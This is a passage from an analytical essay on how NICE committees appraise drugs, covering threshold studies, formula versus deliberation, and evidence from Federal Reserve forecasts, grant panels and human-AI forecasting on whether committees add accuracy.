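Cerri, Knapp and Fernández (2013), in *Decision making by NICE*, found a larger role for the circumstances of the appraisal. They studied 118 drugs that NICE appraised between 2004 and 2009 and distinguished three outcomes: recommended, restricted to some patients or conditions of use, and not recommended. Four of the 32 factors they collected were associated with the outcome. Two concerned the evidence, which were the cost-effectiveness ratio and whether trials had shown the drug to be statistically superior on their main measure. The other two concerned the circumstances, which were the year of the appraisal and the number of drugs it covered.

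Each additional drug in an appraisal raised the odds of a restriction, rather than a full recommendation, by about 60%. This may be because a committee that compares several similar drugs can tell doctors to start with the cheapest, which Cerri and colleagues counted as a restriction. The odds of a rejection also nearly doubled each year, which is harder to explain, although only 17 of the 118 drugs were rejected. Dakin and colleagues, who studied more decisions over a longer period, found no significant change over time.

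Cerri and colleagues report that their four factors explained about 26% of the variation in outcomes. That figure is on a different scale from the 82%, which is the share of decisions matched. On a measure of fit similar to Cerri and colleagues', Dakin and colleagues' model with the ratio alone scored 0.33, so a model can match four decisions in five and still leave most of the variation unexplained.

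### Which ratios committees accept now

More recent studies have mostly looked at the highest ratio a committee said it would accept. Taylor, Batteson and Critchlow (2025), in *NICE decision-making ICER threshold analysis*, analysed 529 decisions from 2010 to 2024. (In such titles, ICER means the cost-effectiveness ratio, not the US institute.) The average limit fell from £27,065 in 2010–2015 to £26,210 in 2016–2021 and £24,427 in 2022–2024. The ABPI, which represents drug companies, commissioned the study.

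The fall is less certain than it appears. Taylor and colleagues could put a number on the limit in only 219 decisions, and they assumed 98 of those numbers. Under rules that NICE has since replaced with its severity multiplier, committees could accept up to £50,000 for treatments at the end of life. The researchers entered £27,000 for most of these drugs to put them on the ordinary scale. The many £27,000 entries therefore raise the earlier averages. Without those 98 decisions, the average still fell, but the change in the distribution of limits was no longer statistically significant.

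An earlier study, Critchlow and Lilley's *A 10-Year Review of the Willingness-to-Pay (WTP) Thresholds for Single Technology Appraisals* (2024), points the other way. It examined 482 appraisals and found that the guidance explicitly named the lower end of the range in 47 and the upper end in 44. More than half of the 44 dated from 2021 or later. Critchlow and Lilley took this as a sign that committees had become more willing to recognise wider benefits. Both trends could partly reflect better reporting, because if committees now state their limit more often, a search of the guidance will find more limits at both ends.

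Reporting has improved. *NICE Committee Decisions and Reasoning Around Acceptable ICERs*, presented by Kievit, Ackermann and colleagues at a conference in November 2026, covers 53 appraisals from the year before the range rose to £25,000–£35,000. Committees routinely stated and justified a position, though often in loose terms such as "towards the lower end". The researchers found no clear differences between committees, and no move towards higher limits after the government announced the change.

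There is very little evidence from the period since April 2026. In *How Have NICE Committees Applied the New Cost Effectiveness Thresholds*, Bean, Monteil and Hewitt, who work for a consultancy, compared 12 appraisals under the new range with 13 from a year earlier. Four of the 12 were at the upper end of the range or above it, compared with two of the 13. Bean and colleagues conclude that committees are using the new range in full, but a difference of two appraisals could easily be chance. The comparison also included only positive verdicts, so it can't show whether committees now reject fewer treatments.

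The most common position was the middle of the range, both before and after the range changed. If that holds up in larger samples, committees have carried on much as they did, but the same wording now means £30,000 instead of £25,000.

### Who chooses the number

These studies do not prove that committees do little beyond comparing a ratio with a limit, because the ratios in them depend partly on the committee's own judgment. Dakin and colleagues excluded any ratio that the guidance said the committee did not believe, and Cerri and colleagues used the ratio the committee had accepted wherever the guidance gave it.

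Suppose the company estimates a ratio of £28,000 for the imaginary cancer drug, but the committee settles on £35,000 because its members take a different view of how long the drug works. The committee's limit is £30,000, so it rejects the drug, which it would have approved at the company's figure. The members' view of how long the drug works therefore decided the case. If a researcher recorded only the £35,000 ratio and the rejection, the ratio would seem to have predicted the verdict.

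A committee moved by patients' testimony could decide first and then choose assumptions that produce a cost-effectiveness ratio to support its decision. In the data, it would look more rule-bound than an honest committee, because regression can't distinguish a ratio that led to the verdict from one that followed it.

Dakin and colleagues read the guidance for 22 rejections to which their models had given a good chance of approval. In nine of them, the committee had judged that the true ratio was substantially higher than the reported one, without saying by how much.

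Where a decision had several possible ratios, the researchers also tried using the lowest if NICE had recommended the treatment and the highest if it had not. The match rose to 93%, and they suggested that about two-thirds of the errors might come from not knowing which ratio the committee had relied on. That estimate is probably too high, because using the verdict to choose the ratio makes the two fit better.

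The ABPI's *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025) collects companies' accounts of 112 appraisals, about half of those NICE completed between August 2022 and May 2025. The committee's ratio was clear in 78 appraisals, and in 46 of these (59%) it was closer to the academic group's figure than to the company's. The share rose from 55% in 2023–24 to 70% in 2024–25. Where companies detailed individual assumptions, the committee had mostly preferred the academic group's in 13 appraisals and the company's in three.

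The ABPI has an interest in these figures because it wants committees to be less cautious. Its member companies supplied the data and chose which appraisals to report in detail. Their claim that committees had counted the same doubt twice in seven of 35 appraisals is particularly open to bias, because it requires a judgement about why the committee set its limit where it did. Deciding which of two published ratios is closer to a third ratio involves much less judgement. Even if the exact shares are off, committees evidently don't routinely adopt one side's model.

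Companies also influence the number through the discounts they offer. NICE now recommends 91% of treatments, so a formula that approved every treatment would match about nine in ten of its verdicts. That is a better match than Dakin and colleagues' model achieved in its own period, but the formula would be useless. It would also stop working as soon as companies learned of it, because they would no longer have a reason to offer discounts.

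A fairer test of a formula would use only what was available before the meeting. Researchers could check how well the company's ratio and the academic group's ratio, each calculated at the price then on offer, predict the verdict. If both predicted it poorly and the committee's own ratio predicted it well, the verdict would depend largely on which assumptions the members chose. The test would not show whether those assumptions were more accurate than the others.

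### The case for a formula

A committee's judgement can be useful but inconsistent. Two committees might reach different verdicts on the same file because one has a more sceptical chair or heard a more persuasive witness. Statisticians call such unwanted variation noise. A formula removes it because the same inputs always give the same answer.

A formula would also let a company work out before a trial what result it would need, and let patient groups argue about how much weight severity should get before any particular drug was at stake. NICE already uses formulas for parts of the process. Its severity multiplier is one, and the £5,000 it automatically added to committees' limits in paused appraisals was another.

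The current amount of noise is unclear. When Dakin and colleagues added the identity of the committee to their model, predictions improved slightly, but the committees did not differ significantly. Kievit and colleagues found no clear differences either, but the companies in the ABPI survey said committees vary in how they handle uncertainty. These comparisons are all weak because each committee appraises different drugs. To measure noise directly, NICE would have to have two committees appraise the same file separately.

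The argument from transparency has better support. Taylor and colleagues examined 529 decisions, of which 203 mentioned only the standard range and another 99 stated no clear limit. Even the health economist Tony Culyer, who has argued for deliberative processes, wrote in 2009, "I do not think NICE is very good at weighing qualitative factors explicitly" (quoted by Dakin and colleagues).

### Score, weight and add

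Multi-criteria decision analysis is the best-known way to turn all of a committee's considerations into a formula. Someone lists the criteria and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Each treatment gets a score on every criterion, say from 0 to 100. A treatment's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight of its criterion.

Suppose a health system uses three criteria to compare a cheap drug for a mild skin condition with an expensive one for a fatal cancer.

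| Criterion | Weight | Skin drug: score | Skin drug: weighted | Cancer drug: score | Cancer drug: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for money | 0.5 | 80 | 40 | 30 | 15 |
| Severity of illness | 0.3 | 20 | 6 | 100 | 30 |
| Strength of evidence | 0.2 | 90 | 18 | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 64 | | 55 |

The skin drug wins by 64 to 55. If the weights for value for money and severity were both 0.4, the cancer drug would win by 62 to 58. Anyone who disagrees with the result can see which weight to dispute. But a shift of 0.1 is enough to reverse the result, and few people could defend or reject a shift that small with confidence.

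Adding up scores also lets a strength on one criterion make up for total failure on another. Imagine a second cancer drug with no clinical evidence, whose maker has built an optimistic economic model. It scores 60 for value for money, 100 for severity and 0 for evidence. Under the original weights, its total is 30 + 30 + 0 = 60, which beats the cancer drug that has been through a trial. Committees don't reason like this. In Dakin and colleagues' data, NICE rejected 70 treatments for lack of clinical evidence without going on to consider the cost-effectiveness ratio.

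A designer can fix that problem by requiring a minimum score for evidence. Overlap between the criteria is more troublesome. Weak evidence already makes the cost-effectiveness ratio less certain, and NICE's multiplier already builds severity into the ratio, so the table may count both twice. A score of 64 also doesn't measure how much health other patients would lose through displaced care if the NHS paid for the skin drug, and a pass mark of 60 would have to be justified by what the money could do elsewhere.

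A formula also needs weights. Researchers can infer them by asking people to choose between pairs of imaginary treatments, but they still have to decide whom to ask. The US institute gave up on having its own panels set the weights.

In *Can MCDA Informed AI Improve Consistency in HTA Decisions* (2026), Hayden Holmes of the York Health Economics Consortium used this kind of analysis to imitate a NICE committee. Holmes used commercial software to set weights for clinical effectiveness, uncertainty, sustainability, equity and health need, combined them with the cost-effectiveness figures in published committee papers, and compared the resulting recommendations with NICE's. They generally agreed. Where they disagreed, the published reports didn't make clear why, and changing the weights made little difference.

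Holmes concludes that committees rely on "human factors" and may not value the additional criteria consistently. At least part of the result has a simpler explanation. If cost-effectiveness dominates the verdict, changing the other weights will rarely alter it, however consistently the committee applies them. Similarly, Dakin and colleagues lost only a few points of accuracy when they dropped every factor except the cost-effectiveness ratio. General agreement is also easy to achieve when NICE says yes nine times in ten, and Holmes's conference abstract gives no match rate to compare with that figure. The unexplained mismatches are the more useful finding, because those are the cases a company or a patient would most want explained.

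### The case for deliberation

Küçükuncular and Culyer (2026) argue for deliberation because people must judge how to combine different kinds of evidence, values are contested, and decision-makers owe the people affected reasons for their decisions.

A committee appraising the imaginary cancer drug might have results from a two-year trial, a doctor's account of what happens when patients stop treatment, and a patient's description of a side effect that the quality-of-life questionnaire misses. There is no standard way to convert the doctor's experience into months of survival. Someone has to ask how many patients the doctor has seen, whether they resemble those in the trial, and whether the academic group has already allowed for what the doctor describes.

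That argument is strong against a formula that uses raw evidence, but weaker against one that uses members' judgements. Members could discuss how long the effect lasts, write down an estimate and let the formula calculate the rest. NICE's procedure is already close to this, so the disagreement is mainly about the last step, where members decide how high a cost-effectiveness ratio to accept.

The argument about values matters most at that step. Baltussen, Jansen and colleagues (2016), in *Priority Setting for Universal Health Coverage*, object to health agencies treating better cost-effectiveness figures as the answer to every question of priority. People also care about the worst off and about protecting families from ruinous bills, for example, and can reasonably disagree about how much each should count. Baltussen and colleagues draw on Norman Daniels and James Sabin, who argued that people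 are more likely to agree on a fair procedure than on a ranking of values. Those who accept the procedure may then accept a decision they would not have made themselves.

A defender of formulas can reply that committees don't avoid the problem. Thirteen unelected members who discuss a drug in private also apply weights, but outsiders can't see what those weights are. If people disagree about the values, that could be a reason to argue about them in public, fix the weights once and apply them to everyone. This reply works for considerations that arise in every appraisal, such as severity, but less well for unforeseen ones, because a formula gives them a weight of zero.

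Baltussen and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a few widely accepted core criteria, including cost-effectiveness, would apply by default, and a decision-maker who set one aside would have to give compelling reasons. Decision-makers would add other criteria through deliberation, as each case required. This would keep much of a formula's consistency, and others could examine the explanation for each departure. But if departures became routine, the default criteria would have little effect on decisions.

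The researchers have tried a deliberative process in West Java, Indonesia, where they helped the provincial authorities draw up a plan against HIV. A panel of interested parties agreed on criteria, listed possible measures, looked at evidence on each and ranked them through discussion. Members later said that the process had improved the quality of decision-making. This is evidence that they accepted the process, but not that the plan prevented more infections than a ranking by cost-effectiveness would have. The researchers also acknowledge that such panels cost too much to set up from scratch everywhere, and that a group of people with vested interests may not speak for the public.

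The duty to give reasons applies most clearly to patients whom a decision leaves without a treatment. They could be told, accurately, that their drug scored 55 and the pass mark is 60, but they could reasonably want to know why severity had a weight of 0.3. A committee can respond to the substance of that objection, but the 302 decisions in which Taylor and colleagues found no specific limit suggest that it often failed to. Members give each other reasons when they deliberate, and how much anyone else learns of those reasons depends on what the committee writes down.

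### What would count as a better decision

Daniels and Sabin set four conditions for a fair process, and Baltussen and colleagues adopt them. Roughly, the decision-maker must publish its reasons (transparency), the people affected must be able to recognise those reasons as relevant (relevance) and challenge the result (appeal), and somebody must make sure that all this happens (enforcement).

Researchers can measure some of this easily. To assess transparency, they can count how often the guidance states and explains a limit, as Taylor and colleagues and Kievit and colleagues have begun to do. They can also record how many appeals succeed and whether the verdict then changes. But counting published reasons doesn't show that they were the real ones, and few appeals could mean either that people are satisfied or that they think appealing is hopeless.

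Relevance is harder to measure. A survey could ask patients, doctors and companies whether they found a committee's reasons acceptable, but it would have to include those who lost, because winners tend to think well of a process. It would also need a comparison, such as giving some people a committee's explanation and others a formula's for the same verdict. If the second group accepted the verdict just as readily, the argument that people are owed deliberated reasons would be somewhat weaker in practice, although someone who regards reasons as a matter of respect would still hold it.

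A formula could meet all four conditions if an agency published the weights, let people contest them and heard appeals about the scores.

Estimates of how well a drug works can be tested more directly. When NICE funds a drug for a limited period while the company collects more data, the drug later returns for a second appraisal. By then, the company, the academic group and the committee have each estimated how well the drug would do, and those estimates can be compared with longer follow-up. With enough such cases, researchers could find out whose estimates had been closest. The ABPI's sample includes seven, which would be too few, and these drugs are not typical because they are the ones committees found hardest to judge.

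## Do committees predict better than the numbers they are given?

When a NICE committee decides that a drug's effect will fade more slowly than the academic group believes, it is making a prediction. To find out whether such predictions are better than those in the academics' models, researchers need three numbers from each of many cases: the analysts' forecast, the committee's forecast after seeing it, and the outcome.

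### The test of added accuracy

Call the analysts' forecast S (for staff), the committee's forecast P (for policymakers) and the outcome X. The usual test fits the equation

X = a + b × S + c × P + error

to all the cases at once, choosing the values of a, b and c that make the squared errors as small as possible. The constant a corrects for any steady bias. The weights b and c tell someone who has both forecasts how far to rely on each. If c is zero, that person can ignore the committee's forecast and lose nothing.

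When the two weights add up to 1, as they roughly do in most of the central bank studies below, the best combined forecast (leaving the constant aside) is

S + c × (P − S)

so c is the share of the committee's change that a reader should accept. Suppose the analysts predict inflation of 3% and the committee raises this to 4%. If c is 1, the best forecast is 4%. If c is 0.5, it is 3.5%, and if c is 0, it is still 3%. A negative c means that the committee's changes tend to go in the wrong direction.

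Combining a committee's forecast with the analysts' can improve accuracy even if the committee is no more accurate than the analysts. Suppose the analysts' squared error averages 1, the committee's averages 2, and their errors are independent. The best weighted average of the two forecasts gives two-thirds of the weight to the analysts and one-third to the committee, and its squared error averages 0.67. But if a committee just moves the analysts' number slightly up or down at random, its forecast should get no weight, even though it will be almost as accurate as theirs.

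A committee that always repeats the analysts' number is exactly as accurate as they are and adds nothing, so agreement with the analysts is no sign of good judgement. Agreement with a later official decision is no better a measure. If the FDA usually follows its panels, that may only mean it defers to them, and both can be wrong about a drug. The relevant outcome is how the drug performs in patients.

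Few committees write down a numerical forecast that anyone can score. Central banks do, so most of the direct evidence comes from them.

### The Federal Reserve's committee and its staff

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates in the United States. Nineteen people take part in its discussions, and twelve of them vote. About a week before each meeting, the Federal Reserve's economists send them a detailed forecast, which stays confidential for five years. Members also make their own forecasts, and the Federal Reserve publishes a summary of them.

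*The FOMC versus the Staff* (Romer and Romer, 2008) applied the test to forecasts from 1979 to 2001. The committee then published forecasts twice a year, in February and July. Members usually had the staff's figures when they prepared their own, and they could revise their forecasts for about a week after the meeting. They therefore had up to two weeks of extra data, and they knew more than the staff about their own plans for interest rates. Romer and Romer used as the committee's forecast the midpoint of the members' figures after the Federal Reserve had dropped the extremes, typically the three highest and three lowest.

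| Variable | Weight on staff (standard error) | Weight on committee (standard error) | Staff's mean squared error | Committee's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1.10 (0.39) | −0.10 (0.37) | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Unemployment | 0.97 (0.38) | −0.03 (0.40) | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Growth | 0.25 (0.49) | 0.63 (0.52) | 2.10 | 1.99 |

When a regression uses both forecasts to predict inflation and unemployment, the committee's forecast gets a weight of essentially zero and the staff's gets essentially one. If members had used the staff's forecast well, these weights would have been reversed, because the committee's forecast would already have contained everything useful in the staff's. Instead, members started with a good forecast and lost some of its information. For growth, the committee's forecast was slightly better than the staff's, but the two were too similar for the regression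 to show which should get the weight.

The standard errors are large. The 95% range for the committee's weight on inflation runs from about −0.8 to 0.6, so this estimate alone doesn't rule out a useful contribution. A second method, which allowed for the different lengths of the forecasts, gave a weight of −0.38 for inflation with a narrower range, up to about 0.1. For unemployment, it gave a weight of 0.17 with a wide margin of error. The case against the committee is therefore fairly strong for inflation and weaker for unemployment.

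Romer and Romer also split the period in two. The committee's weight on growth was −0.03 before 1991 and a statistically significant 1.74 from 1991 on. Its weight on unemployment rose from −0.66 to 0.35, but neither was clearly different from zero. Its weight on inflation was negative in both periods.

The committee seems to have acted on its own forecasts. When it expected inflation to be one percentage point higher than the staff did, interest rates rose by about 0.3 points more than its usual response to the staff forecast would imply. That estimate is also imprecise, so Romer and Romer read the transcripts of three meetings where the gap was especially wide. In July 1979, members expected more inflation than the staff and kept interest rates high, but the staff's forecast turned out to be closer. In February 1991, Chairman Alan Greenspan said, "I think the inflation forecast is too high,"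 and argued that rates might have to come down further. This time, the committee's forecast was closer.

Romer and Romer suggested that the staff present policy options with a forecast for each, and that the committee accept those forecasts and choose among the options. A NICE committee following the same approach would accept the academic group's cost-effectiveness ratio as the prediction and make only the value judgement of how high a ratio to allow.

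### Objections to the contest

Franses, McAleer and Legerstee (2008), in *Does the FOMC Have Expertise, and Can It Forecast?*, challenged the statistics, arguing that the committee's published forecast mixes expertise with random error and that this error distorts the weight in an ordinary regression. When they used a method designed to correct for this, the staff still did better on inflation, but neither forecast had a significant weight for unemployment or growth. They judged the overall result a tie because the staff was better on inflation, the committee was better on growth, and neither was clearly better on unemployment.

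Their correction estimates how useful the committee's forecast would be without the random error, which is a different question from Romer and Romer's. Anyone who reads the published forecast gets the error too, so the ordinary regression is the right guide for that reader.

Franses and colleagues also reported that the committee had "statistically significant expertise". They tested this by checking whether recent inflation, unemployment and growth helped to predict the committee's forecast after allowing for the staff's. These data did help, so members were not departing from the staff's forecast at random. But a systematic departure can still be a mistake, and the staff had access to the same data.

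*Do Central Banks' Forecasts Take Into Account Public Opinion and Views?* (Nunes) offers an explanation for the committee's departures from the staff's forecasts. It compares the committee's forecasts with those of the White House and a survey of private forecasters. On inflation, the committee typically moved about a quarter of the way from the staff's figure towards the White House's. If the staff expected 3% and the White House 5%, the committee would typically have said about 3.5%. When the committee departed from the staff's figure, it moved in the direction of the White House's about three times in four.

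The best weight on the White House's inflation forecast was about zero, so the committee lost accuracy by moving towards it. Five of the six weights that Nunes examined were too high for the best accuracy. The sixth, on private forecasters' view of growth, was too low. Nunes could not prove that members were copying anyone, because they may have shared the outsiders' views. Blending forecasts is also defensible, because the committee was designed by law to represent a range of opinion, and forecasters often recommend averaging several sources when nobody knows which will do best next. Even so, a committee that blends in weaker public forecasts isn't adding private knowledge of its own.

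A more radical defence comes from Ellison and Sargent (2009), who argue in *A defence of the FOMC* that the committee published a worst-case forecast rather than a prediction of the most likely outcome. They suppose that members don't fully trust the staff's model and want a policy that works tolerably well even if the model is wrong. To find one, a policymaker can imagine an opponent who distorts the model in the most harmful way but faces a penalty that grows with the size of the distortion, and then choose the best policy against that opponent. The worst case is the economy that results from the distortion. A forecast of it would be less accurate than the staff's forecast if the staff's model was roughly right, but it would still influence interest rates.

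The committee forecast higher inflation than the staff but lower unemployment, so its forecasts did not look like an obvious worst case. Ellison and Sargent found that their model could produce this combination with plausible settings. In the model, high inflation and low unemployment together signal that the trouble will last.

This shows only that the committee could have behaved sensibly. The constant a in the test already absorbs steady pessimism, so a worst-case forecast loses its weight only if the gap between it and the staff's forecast varies over time in ways that have little to do with later outcomes. Another difficulty, raised by Nunes, is that the committee's departures from the staff resembled those of private forecasters, who don't set interest rates and have no reason to publish worst cases. Even if Ellison and Sargent are right, the committee's numbers are still a poor guide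 to what will happen.

The same ambiguity could arise in health technology assessment. A NICE committee that chooses a pessimistic figure for a drug's long-term effect may believe the figure, or may want a decision that will be safe if the company's estimate is wrong. Nobody can fairly score the figure as a prediction without knowing the committee's reason for choosing it.

### The later record

Binder and Wetzel (2018), in *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited*, extended the comparison and found that in more recent years the committee had improved on the staff's forecasts, especially when economic conditions were unfavourable or uncertain. In a passage quoted by the blog Unassuming Economist (2018), they note that human adjustments to a model can introduce psychological biases but can also make up for the model's limitations, and may be most valuable when events have few close precedents.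 A statistical model is fitted to past cases, which provide little relevant data for a new kind of banking crisis.

Filippou, Mitchell and Nguyen (2023) reran Romer and Romer's regression with data up to 2017. The committee's weight was 0.61 for unemployment and 0.54 for growth, compared with 0.30 and 0.22 for the staff. Romer and Romer had also found a larger weight for the committee on growth, but not on unemployment. Neither of the committee's new weights was estimated precisely enough to rule out zero.

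Filippou and colleagues then counted how often the word "risk" appeared in the transcripts of the committee's meetings and in the staff's written report. When they added these counts to the regression, the weight on the committee's unemployment forecast rose to 0.84 and became statistically significant. The counts also helped predict unemployment, which tended to turn out higher than both forecasts implied when the committee talked about risk a lot and the staff did not. But the researchers fitted these equations to the same years they were explaining, which makes any equation look more accurate than it is, and the transcripts are published five years after the meetings.

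A simpler comparison suggests that neither side had much of an advantage by then. Brookings' *The Fed staff forecast vs. the median FOMC forecast* compared 142 pairs of forecasts from 2007 to 2017 and found almost identical accuracy. The staff and committee forecasts of the following year's growth differed by only 0.21 percentage points on average, and their errors were highly correlated. When two forecasts are this close, it is hard to estimate by regression how much weight each should get, and a reader gains little from having both.

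The committee's inflation forecast was higher than the staff's in 75% of the pairs and lower in only two. A reader could correct such a consistent bias without knowing anything about the economy. The San Francisco Fed's *Examining the Performance of FOMC Inflation Forecasts* (2024) found that the committee also responded too slowly to new information. When it revised its inflation forecast for a given year, it typically didn't revise it far enough, so the size of past revisions helped to predict the remaining error. A simple formula could therefore have made the forecasts more accurate.

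The staff's forecasts have also become easier to beat. Their inflation forecasts used to be clearly better than those of private economists, but Chudik and Martínez García found in *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises* that private forecasts were about as good on average in the calm years before the pandemic. Some of the committee's apparent improvement could therefore reflect the staff losing their advantage.

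### Information that the vote leaves out

A committee's discussion may contain useful information that its published forecast does not. Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026), in *Reading the Room with AI*, tested this on the Federal Reserve's minutes, which come out three weeks after each meeting. They started with a statistical model that predicts US growth over the next four quarters from 123 public data series. They then added several measures of what happened in the meeting, one at a time, and checked whether each one improved the predictions for 70 quarters between 2008 and 2026.

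The most successful measure was an index of hidden dissent. Two other researchers, Tsang and Yang, had trained a language model to recognise how members write when they formally dissent, and had used it to score disagreement that appeared in the minutes but not in the vote. Adding the index reduced the prediction error by 4.1%, measured across the whole range of possible outcomes rather than only the central forecast. Adding an index of financial conditions as well brought the reduction to 5.9%. Neither the committee's own growth projections nor its stated view of the balance of risks improved the predictions.

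Growth tended to be higher than the public data implied when disagreement was high, and lower when disagreement was low. High disagreement did not mean that growth was harder to predict. The index also improved the model's predictions when Ortiz and Rodrigo included the staff's own forecast, for the 50 quarters in which they had one.

The researchers chose their main tests before producing any forecasts, which makes a chance result less likely. They also included the length of the minutes as a placebo, and it made the predictions worse. But their 70 overlapping forecasts contain only about as much information as 20 independent ones. A second measure of disagreement, based on phrases such as "a few" or "most" participants, did not improve the predictions. Neither did disagreement in what members said, measured from transcripts for 41 of the quarters. It is hard to see why disagreement in the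 official summary should predict growth if disagreement in the discussion does not. The study is good evidence that the minutes contain useful information, but weaker evidence that the discussion created it.

### Other central banks

*Central Bank Forecasting* (Binder and Sekkel, 2023) reviews research on four central banks. At the Bank of Canada, the Governing Council's forecasts were more accurate than the staff's for inflation but not for growth. The council receives business and consumer surveys and an economic update in the weeks between the staff's presentation and the published forecast, so its advantage may come from newer information.

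The survey also cites a study by Ellis and Liu that separates the members of the Federal Reserve's committee by their jobs. The presidents of the regional banks improved on the staff's forecasts of the real economy, and the governors in Washington improved on the inflation forecasts. The presidents spend their time with businesses in their districts, which could give them early news about hiring and production. Using one midpoint to represent the whole committee can hide such useful knowledge.

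Researchers cannot run this test on the Bank of England or the European Central Bank, because it requires both a committee forecast and a separate staff forecast. The Bank of England publishes its committee's forecast but no separate staff forecast, and the European Central Bank's Governing Council makes no forecast of its own.

### Panels that score grant applications

Grant review is closer to the work of a health technology committee, because a panel of specialists reads and scores a file on each proposal. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health funded between 1980 and 2008. It tested whether a panel's score predicted a project's later publications, citations and patents after accounting for the applicant's past publications, past grants, institution and career stage. This shows whether the panel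 adds accuracy to the applicant's record, which takes the place of the staff forecast here.

Among applicants with similar records, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. Reviewers evidently saw something in the proposals that was not in the applicants' records.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reached a less favourable conclusion from the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They found that the scores were poor at separating more productive projects from less productive ones among the 102,740 funded grants that panels had placed in the top 20%. They looked only at this group because the NIH often has money for only about one application in ten, so its hardest choices are among good proposals.

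Both results can be true, because a panel may be able to tell a strong proposal from a mediocre one but not to rank the strong ones. A committee's good overall record may therefore be little evidence of how well it makes close calls, which are the decisions where people most want its judgement. Neither study could follow the projects the panels rejected, and citations measure how much attention research gets, which is only part of its value.

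### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple statistical rules predicted the same things, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. The rules did at least as well as the clinicians in almost all of them.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 such studies from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas. Experts did relatively worse when they had material from an interview, which should concern any committee that gives a lot of weight to live testimony.

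These studies mostly tested individuals rather than committees. They also compared the expert's predictions with the formula's, whereas the test of added accuracy measures whether the expert can improve on the formula after seeing its answer. An expert who predicts less accurately than the formula may still know something useful.

In Meehl's example of this, a formula correctly predicts that a man will go to the cinema on most Friday evenings, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should overrule it. People tend to see such exceptions too often, however. A committee member who hears a moving account from one patient has to decide whether it reveals something missing from the model or only illustrates a case already included in it.

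### When people adjust a forecast

In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) studied more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies. In each company, software forecast a product's sales, and planners could change the forecast before the company ordered stock. The researchers compared both versions with actual sales.

The planners improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large changes to the forecasts tended to help, perhaps because planners made them when they knew about something specific, such as a promotion. Small changes often reduced accuracy. Planners did worse when they raised a forecast than when they lowered it, and their increases were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests they were too optimistic.

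This is the closest parallel to a committee that revises a model's assumptions, although the planners were not a formal committee and had no vote. It suggests that members should change a number only if they can name a fact missing from the model. Trimming every company estimate slightly, out of general caution, is the kind of change that helped least in the sales data. But caution may be more justified at NICE, because companies that want a high price have a reason to submit optimistic estimates, while the planners' software forecasts were not subject to that incentive.

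### People and AI predictions

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with an AI system. On average, the two together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Working together improved the result when people were better than the AI, but people tended to make the result worse when the AI was better, as one would expect if they couldn't tell which of its answers to overrule. Most of the experiments tested individuals rather than committees, and the AI systems were much weaker than those of 2026.

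A combination can fail in this way even if both sides have something to contribute. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) put 31 yes-or-no questions about future events to 12 language models. The models' median forecast was about as accurate as that of 925 people in a forecasting tournament. The study then showed two of the models the human crowd's median answer and let them revise their own. Their accuracy improved by 17% to 28%, but a plain average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still. The models failed to use all of the information in the human forecast, much as the Federal Reserve's committee failed to use all of the information in its staff's inflation forecast.

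The human crowd in that study was not a committee, and the AI models dated from 2023. People may have less to add when the models are newer, so an organisation that relies on such a comparison would have to repeat it for each generation of models.

### When a committee is likely to help

People are most likely to improve on a model when they have information that it lacks. The Bank of Canada's council had newer data than its staff, and the sales planners may have known about promotions that were missing from the software's data. Binder and Wetzel's results for bad and uncertain times suggest that the case for judgement is also stronger when conditions have changed since the period covered by the model's data. But committee members also have few precedents to learn from at such times.

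Members also need to find out how their earlier predictions turned out. Kahneman, a critic of expert intuition, and Klein, a defender of it, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people develop reliable intuition only where events follow regular patterns and they get enough practice with feedback. Sales planners learn within weeks whether their forecasts were right, while the Federal Reserve's members wait about a year, and their errors still followed predictable patterns.

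Studies that predict NICE's verdicts, by Dakin and colleagues and others, do not show whether the committees' changes to the models make them more or less accurate. The studies tested what the committees decided and did not compare the committees' estimates with what later happened to patients. Doctors and patients attend committee meetings and can point out what a model has missed. But a committee may wait many years to learn how long a drug's effect lasts, and often nobody tells it.

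Researchers could apply the central bank test to the company's, the academic group's and the committee's estimates for more than the few drugs that return to NICE for a second appraisal. Companies often keep following trial patients whatever NICE decides, so the test could include some rejected drugs. Romer and Romer had 68 forecasts from 22 years, and their estimates were still imprecise. NICE's committees would produce that many forecasts in about a year if they recorded a numerical one for every treatment they recommend, although the outcomes would take much longer to arrive.

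## When does discussion improve a group's judgement?

A committee can judge better than its individual members for two reasons. Combining their separate opinions cancels out some of their errors, even without a meeting, and discussion may then change those opinions for the better. Discussion is worthwhile only if it improves on the gain from combining opinions, which is easy to calculate.

### Votes without a meeting

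In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how often a majority is right when its members vote independently. If three people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78% of the time. With eleven such voters the figure is 92%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows. But if each of the eleven is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 25% of the time.

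*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) calls such results the technical core of the argument that democracies make good decisions. Their problematic assumption is that votes are independent. People who have never met can still make the same mistake for the same reason, and *Independence Revisited*, a chapter on Condorcet's theorem, explains that a ban on talking is neither necessary nor sufficient to make votes independent.

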